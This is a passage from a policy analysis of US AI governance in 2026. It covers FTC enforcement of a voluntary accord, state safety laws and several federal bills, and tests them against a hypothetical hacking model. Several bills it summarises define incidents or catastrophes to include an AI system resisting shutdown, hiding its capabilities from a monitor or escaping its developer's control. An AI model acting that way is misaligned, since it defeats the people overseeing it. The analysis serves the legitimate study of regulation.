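A company that signs the accord makes a public claim about itself, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive their customers. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects their decision. The FTC has used this power against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor, a voluntary privacy scheme for data from Europe. A company can therefore break the law by falsely claiming to follow a scheme, even if the scheme is voluntary.

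Suppose Alder announces in January that an outside auditor has approved its controls, and wins customers as a result. If there was no auditor, the FTC would have a fairly simple case. The accord would also help the FTC, since it presents the controls as a way to build trust with customers.

The case would be much harder if Alder had hired an auditor, ignored most of the advice and kept describing its controls as "robust". The accord uses that word without defining it, so the FTC would struggle to prove the claim false. Alder would probably be safe if it openly left the accord, because it would no longer be claiming to follow it. Anthropic did much the same when it announced that it was dropping its general promise to pause.

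Even a successful case might not cost the company much, because for a first offence of this kind the FTC often gets an order to stop and can seek fines only if the company breaks it. The commissioners would also have to be willing to bring the case, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the president described the accord as "self-policing". The threat of an FTC case could deter outright lies about audits, but it would be a weak way to enforce the rest of the accord.

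### What the government can limit

The table applies the June order and the September accord to Picklock, leaving out export controls.

| What a regulator might limit | Review under the June order | September accord |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Possibly less access for staff during the review | Monitoring by the company itself |
| Release to trusted partners | Officials help choose the partners | No limit |
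| Public service or programming interface | No veto, but the review may delay it | No limit |
| Downloadable weights | Reportedly outside the framework | No limit |
| Security of the weights | Rules only for the government's access | No required level |

The government has the most influence over the choice of trusted partners. This has some value, because officials know which hospitals and utilities are most exposed, and a developer may not. But it is also the influence Londoño feared. Without published criteria, outsiders could not tell whether the government had left a company off the list because of its security or its politics.

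The review reportedly exempts models with open weights, which is hard to defend. A developer that offers Picklock to forty vetted partners would be a candidate for review, while one that puts Picklock's weights online would not. It is reasonable to exempt weak open models, but not one as capable as Picklock. If the reports are right, a developer can avoid the review by choosing the most dangerous form of release.

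Neither document sets a security level. The accord's four layers cover how a model behaves, not its theft. A developer could send Picklock to the NSA, follow every suggestion about partners, pass its audit and still store the weights at SL2. Ten competent criminals could steal them at that level, and the government's copy might well be better protected than the developer's.

Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. Officials are gaining practice at testing models, and companies are getting used to submitting them. But a later president could revoke the order, just as Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day in office.

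Promises made to one president don't reliably bind companies under the next. In July 2023 the Biden administration published a set of voluntary commitments on testing and security, which 16 companies eventually agreed to. After Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked all 16 whether they would keep the commitments, and only some said they would, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The 2024 testing agreements survived the change of government in renegotiated form, perhaps because they required so little of either side.

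## American state laws and the federal bills of 2026

A state law binds an AI company until the state repeals it, a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it, whereas a company's promise to one president may mean little under the next. California, New York and Illinois have made parts of the companies' own safety frameworks compulsory, but none requires approval before a release. In the second half of 2026, members of Congress proposed several ways for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Some of these proposals would also override much of the states' legislation.

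### What the states took from the company frameworks

California's legislature first passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than the state's later law, SB 53. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that would have barred the release of models posing certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December with amendments that removed this ban. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) explains that the amendments brought the act closer to SB 53, which California had just passed.

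*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same pattern elsewhere. The strictest state bills failed, while those that resembled what companies already did became law.

California's new law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes New York's law as a close copy, and the table shows where the two laws differ. California's reporting deadlines come from Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, and New York's start date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

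| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the most duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same |
| At release | A public report with the results of risk assessments | A similar report |
| Security | The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights | Much the same |
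| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | Report within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Suppose the developer of Picklock, the hypothetical hacking model, promises in its framework to guard the weights at SL3 but keeps them at SL2. California's attorney general could sue it under SB 53, whereas under a voluntary framework it would risk only embarrassment. The law also covers internal use to some extent, because large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from that use.

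But the company still chooses what to promise. It could promise only SL2, and it can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, and nothing in the law stopped it. The penalty is also small, since a company with sales of $10 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than an hour.

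Requirements for outside audits have been harder to pass. California's legislators added them to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed them, and New York dropped them after fierce opposition. Illinois's SB 315, which lawmakers approved in 2026, requires annual outside audits from 2028 but otherwise resembles the other two laws. This is an improvement, because without an auditor the attorney general might never learn that Picklock's weights were at SL2.

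A compulsory audit does little good if anyone can call themselves an auditor, and two California bills address this. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and bar them from audits in which they have a financial interest. SB 813, in its original form, would have had the state choose private bodies to certify models and given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over harm their models caused. This defence is much like the liability cap that Kierans and colleagues proposed, and it has the same weakness if certificates are easy to get.

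### How the FRONTIER Act would stop a model

The most detailed federal bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It imposes heavier duties on larger developers.

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when releasing it, and tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours about a serious incident, such as theft of the weights.
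- A developer that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, with revenue above $50 million, must publish and follow a framework, register with the department and hire an independent auditor every year.
- With $10 billion of spending and revenue above $5 billion, it must also hire a verifier that holds a licence from the department.

The auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, and the verifier judges whether the framework is good enough. This does much to solve the main problem with the state laws, which is that a company can comply by promising very little. A verifier that thinks a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

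The verifier tests whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore defend a dangerous model by predicting enormous benefits, which are easy to exaggerate and hard to check. The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which weakens their incentive to be strict, though they can still lose their licences.

The secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophe is a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from one of several causes, including a cyberattack and a model escaping its developer's control.

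Suppose the secretary orders Picklock's developer to stop its release on 1 March. This order is provisional and needs only a preliminary judgement. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this if there is no time. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on that day, the secretary must decide by 10 April and must show that the evidence supports the order.

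The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest. By then, the secretary can replace it with a final order that lasts 90 days, but this requires written findings. A final order issued on 15 April would run until 14 July. The secretary could renew it for 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, with a new finding each time.

If the secretary misses the April deadline, the developer can release Picklock. The department can issue a second provisional order only if the facts are materially different, and it can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force. The deadline gives officials a strong reason to work quickly, but a department with too few testers could miss it and lose its power over a dangerous model.

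The word "imminent" may limit the secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. A model that could foreseeably help with a huge cyberattack arguably presents that risk already, even if nobody is planning an attack. Courts might read the definition more narrowly, but it would be better for Congress to clarify it.

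The bill also relies too much on computing power. The Commerce Department could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. If better techniques keep halving the computing needed for a given performance every eight months, a developer could match a model at today's threshold in two years with an eighth of the computing. The new model would be just as dangerous, but the emergency power wouldn't apply to it. European officials, by contrast, can designate smaller models.

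### Four other ways to block Picklock

On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act to have models reviewed before every release. According to MeriTalk, a publication about government technology, the developer would give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, tests and planned release. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

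If Picklock's developer submitted it on 1 March, the NSA would have until 31 March, or 30 April with an extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing Picklock. This requirement is much stronger than the voluntary review under Trump's June order. The NSA could keep Picklock off the market by recommending a safeguard that nobody knew how to build. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release.

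Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would require companies to be able to cut off users, stop a system from producing answers and shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so only after a serious incident.

An incident counts if, for example, a system resists a shutdown, hides its capabilities from a monitor, or behaves in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

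This bill may not cover new models. It applies to a company that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Picklock earns nothing before its launch, so on a strict reading its developer would be exempt until the following year at the earliest. Homeland Security could fix this when it updates the definitions, which it must do within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

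In September, Senate Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, according to a Reuters account relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.

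Anthropic has also written a bill and shared it with members of Congress. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would let the Commerce Department block a model only if it persuaded a federal judge in Washington. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

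The table applies all five proposals to a planned public release of Picklock by a large developer.

| Proposal | Who could delay Picklock | On what ground | For how long | If the agency misses its deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | The order lapses |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | The review is unfinished, or the developer hasn't carried out the recommendations | 30 days, plus up to 30 more; longer if the developer resists the recommendations | The release can go ahead |
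| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary, probably not before the first release | An incident has already happened | No stated limit | The order stands, and the company's request for reconsideration fails |
| Senate draft | The government, with its exact powers unsettled | Officials judge the model unsafe | Unsettled in September | Unsettled in September |
| Anthropic's draft | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A near-term risk above the harm thresholds | As long as the court orders | No order, so the release can go ahead |

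Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would be the most likely to stop Picklock before its release, because it would require the developer to submit the model even if nobody suspected it was dangerous. Under the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft, officials would first have to notice the danger and then gather evidence that a disaster was close. They would have a plausible case, since a model that can break into hospital networks might also be able to break into a utility's, and the 2003 blackout cost the United States at least $4 billion. But it would be difficult to prove, before anyone had used the model, that such an attack was likely to happen soon.

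Anthropic's thresholds are especially demanding for a power meant to prevent disasters. Baker Botts points out that none of the incidents the leading laboratories had recently disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The summer's break-ins might still count as evidence of worse to come, but a cautious judge could easily disagree.

### Security and internal use

None of the published federal texts names a security level such as SL3 or SL4. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because under it a large developer's framework must cover how the developer prevents theft of its model weights, and the Commerce Department must set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. The department could use that power to require SL4 for any model like Picklock, and would have to review its rules every year. It could then use the licensed verifiers to check the largest companies.

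In an emergency order, the secretary could also make security a condition, for example by forbidding internal use of Picklock until the developer reached SL4. But the power covers development, release and internal use, not storage. If the developer stopped using Picklock but left the weights on a badly protected server, the secretary would have no covered activity to suspend. Congress could fix this by extending the power to storage.

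The Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve a model's weights after a shutdown order but would not specify how securely to store them. Preserving the weights makes sense for investigators, but it would also leave the company holding the file that thieves want. MeriTalk's account of the American AI Security Act and Baker Botts' summary of Anthropic's draft don't mention a required security level. CSIS was surprised that an earlier Anthropic proposal for legislators left out the protection of weights.

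The FRONTIER Act is also the clearest about internal deployment. Large developers would normally report every three months on the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, and verifiers would examine those risks too. The secretary could suspend internal use. The American AI Security Act appears to apply to a model only when its developer wants to release it. Anthropic's draft would let a judge halt a model's "release or use", which may include use inside the company.

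The Kill Switch Act covers only technology that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The Act might therefore not have applied to the breach. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but the text is dated 13 July, more than a week before the disclosure, which probably explains why it fits the incident poorly.

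### A federal ceiling or a federal floor

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still protect children, apply general laws that don't single out AI developers, and regulate how other businesses use AI.

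Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defends this as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. The concern has some merit, because a developer might otherwise have 72 hours to report a serious incident in one state and 15 days in another, with different forms and different officials. But the existing patchwork is not very burdensome, because New York copied most of California's law and a company can usually comply with all the states by following the strictest rule.

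Critics say Congress would be replacing minimum standards that states can strengthen with a maximum. The FRONTIER Act's forerunner, a discussion draft from June, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called that a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill covers fewer subjects, but its ban on state rules has no end date.

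Timing is another problem, because the ban on state rules would take effect immediately, while developers would have a year before they needed a federal framework or audit. The verification requirement could start even later, a year after the department licenses the first verifier with room for a client. California might therefore lose the power to enforce its framework rules months before any federal ones applied. The word "new" might protect the existing laws, but the sponsors evidently don't intend that. The obvious solution is to keep each state rule in force until its federal replacement begins.

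A federal floor would avoid most of these difficulties. Trahan proposed one on 19 November, in an outline that would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules. Lieu also opposes a ceiling, although he accepts that a reasonable federal standard could displace state ones. A floor would leave companies with some duplicate paperwork, but that seems acceptable while nobody knows whether the new federal office will work.

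Some opponents of state laws argue that Congress doesn't need to act, because the Constitution already limits what states can do. It gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have inferred that a state may not burden that trade excessively. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, use this argument against bills in California and New York. They would leave the national AI market to Congress and let states police harmful uses within their borders. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many AI businesses.

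The argument is stronger against a state that tries to control a model's development everywhere than against one that asks for a published report. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold in the state, even though most of those farmers were elsewhere. That decision makes it harder to strike down a state law just because companies in other states must change what they do. The Trump administration still set up a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, and proposed withholding some federal money from states whose rules it considers onerous.

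### The Commerce Department or the security agencies

Gottheimer wants the NSA to do the testing because private evaluators lack the capacity and the security clearances. This is a good argument for Picklock in particular, since few people outside the intelligence agencies know which weaknesses foreign hackers are looking for. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, and might prefer to exploit a flaw that Picklock finds rather than tell the company that could repair it. It also works mostly in secret, so outsiders would struggle to judge whether it treated developers equally.

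The Commerce Department is easier to scrutinise and already has CAISI's testers. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to publish final orders, with some redactions, and send Congress every order within three days. But the department also promotes American business. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes criticism from both parties in November over how the administration had policed chip sales to China. The FRONTIER Act would also give the secretary sole authority over emergency orders and let the secretary choose the official who writes the rules without a Senate vote.

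Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, which would run Lieu's scheme, knows how to deal with attacks on hospitals and utilities but has less experience testing models. It makes sense to let the NSA test models for hacking ability and have a civilian department decide what to do about the results. The department would have to explain its decision publicly, though perhaps without the classified details.

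Another question is whether the White House can bypass whichever regulator Congress chooses. The FRONTIER Act would forbid any other federal action, including by the president, that restricts a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as they did with Anthropic's models in June. They might still claim a different purpose, such as keeping technology away from foreigners, and a court would have to decide whether to believe them.

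### Start-ups and open weights

Strict rules could favour large AI companies over small ones, just as they could favour large DNA suppliers. The FRONTIER Act's spending and revenue thresholds are a reasonable answer, because only a few of the richest developers would have to pay for a verifier. Anthropic's framework, on which the Act's draft is based, similarly covers only companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

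Thresholds don't solve the problem of delay. A company with a dozen products can withstand a 60-day review, but a start-up with one product and enough money for four months may not survive it. A good compromise would be to review small developers first and charge them nothing. Exempting them would be a mistake if their models were as capable as Picklock, because an attack using such a model would be just as harmful whatever the developer's size.

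For open weights, the timing of the government's power matters more than its strength. The NSA review could stop Picklock's developer from putting the weights online, assuming the bill's definition of a covered model includes open ones. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could also prevent the release if officials acted in time. Once other people had downloaded the weights, the order would still bind the developer and anyone knowingly working with the developer, but probably not someone who had downloaded them independently.

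A shutdown capability is even less useful here, since it doesn't affect downloaded copies. Lieu's bill mainly covers companies that sell access through an interface or hosted service, and exempts technology offered only for non-commercial use. A developer that gave Picklock away might therefore have fewer duties than one that sold supervised access. However, the bill directs Homeland Security to consider how developers make weights available when it updates the definitions.

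Supporters of open models would object that a compulsory review could end the free exchange of research and leave open models to Chinese developers. This objection is strong if the review covers every large model, but much weaker if it covers only those with Picklock's abilities, because publishing such a model would also give it to China. Gottheimer has separately proposed keeping Chinese open-weight models off government devices, which might protect federal offices but would not stop criminals from downloading the models.

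### What the Constitution allows

The First Amendment protects speech from government control, and courts are particularly suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they speak. Some courts have applied this protection to software. In 1999 a federal appeals panel found that a licensing system for exporting encryption code violated the First Amendment, although the court later withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case. A developer could argue that publishing model weights is speech too, and that compulsory review is a form of censorship.

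The government has a fairly good reply. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. It held that computer code can be speech but that the government may still regulate what the code does. Weights are harder to defend as expression than ordinary code, because nobody can learn the author's ideas by reading billions of numbers. Still, the Supreme Court has not decided how much protection weights have, and a model's written answers look much more like speech.

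A law's procedure may decide whether it survives in court. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films before cinemas could show them. The Court said a censor must decide quickly and go to court to keep a film off the screen, and a judge must then rule quickly. If judges applied those rules to AI, Anthropic's draft would probably do best, because it requires the government to persuade a judge before blocking anything.

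The American AI Security Act sets officials a firm deadline and lets the release go ahead if they miss it, which should help. The FRONTIER Act is more vulnerable, because no court could review a provisional order before the final one, except on constitutional grounds. A company could be barred from selling its main product for 45 days without a judge considering whether the evidence was sound. Congress could reduce the risk by allowing a quick appeal after about a week, while keeping the order in force.

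A company could also complain that the government had taken away its business without a fair hearing. When the danger is urgent, courts often accept a hearing afterwards, and both the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act provide some form of review. The Kill Switch Act offers weaker protection because the department can reject a company's request by not answering it. The company would then have to rely on the appeals court.

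### After the November elections

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing uncertain because Trump remains president. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

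None of the five proposals had become law by the beginning of December. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

- FRONTIER Act: it has 11 co-sponsors from both parties and was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't accepted her changes. Her version would add rules for AI systems that help to build their successors.
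- American AI Security Act: it went to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees in November, which left very little time.
- AI Kill Switch Act: it is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants a vote before January, when he joins the House Democratic leadership.
- Senate draft: the negotiators had published no text by mid-September. Thune will lose his position as majority leader in January, and Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, so the Democrats will have more say over any new version.
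- Anthropic's draft: it was an early, private proposal in November. A member of Congress would have to introduce it before either chamber could pass it.

Lieu's bill may be the easiest of these to pass because it is short, has a Republican co-author and leaves companies alone until after an incident. That last feature also means it would do the least to control a first release. At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed pausing advanced AI development until Congress creates an agency to protect the public from it. A veto seems very likely if their proposal passes.

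States may act sooner. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have taken full control of six more states. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, is leaving California's legislature for Congress, but other state legislators can copy his work, as New York's did. Those states could add compulsory audits or stricter reporting if Congress passes Trahan's bill, which sets minimum standards, but not if it passes the July version of the FRONTIER Act.
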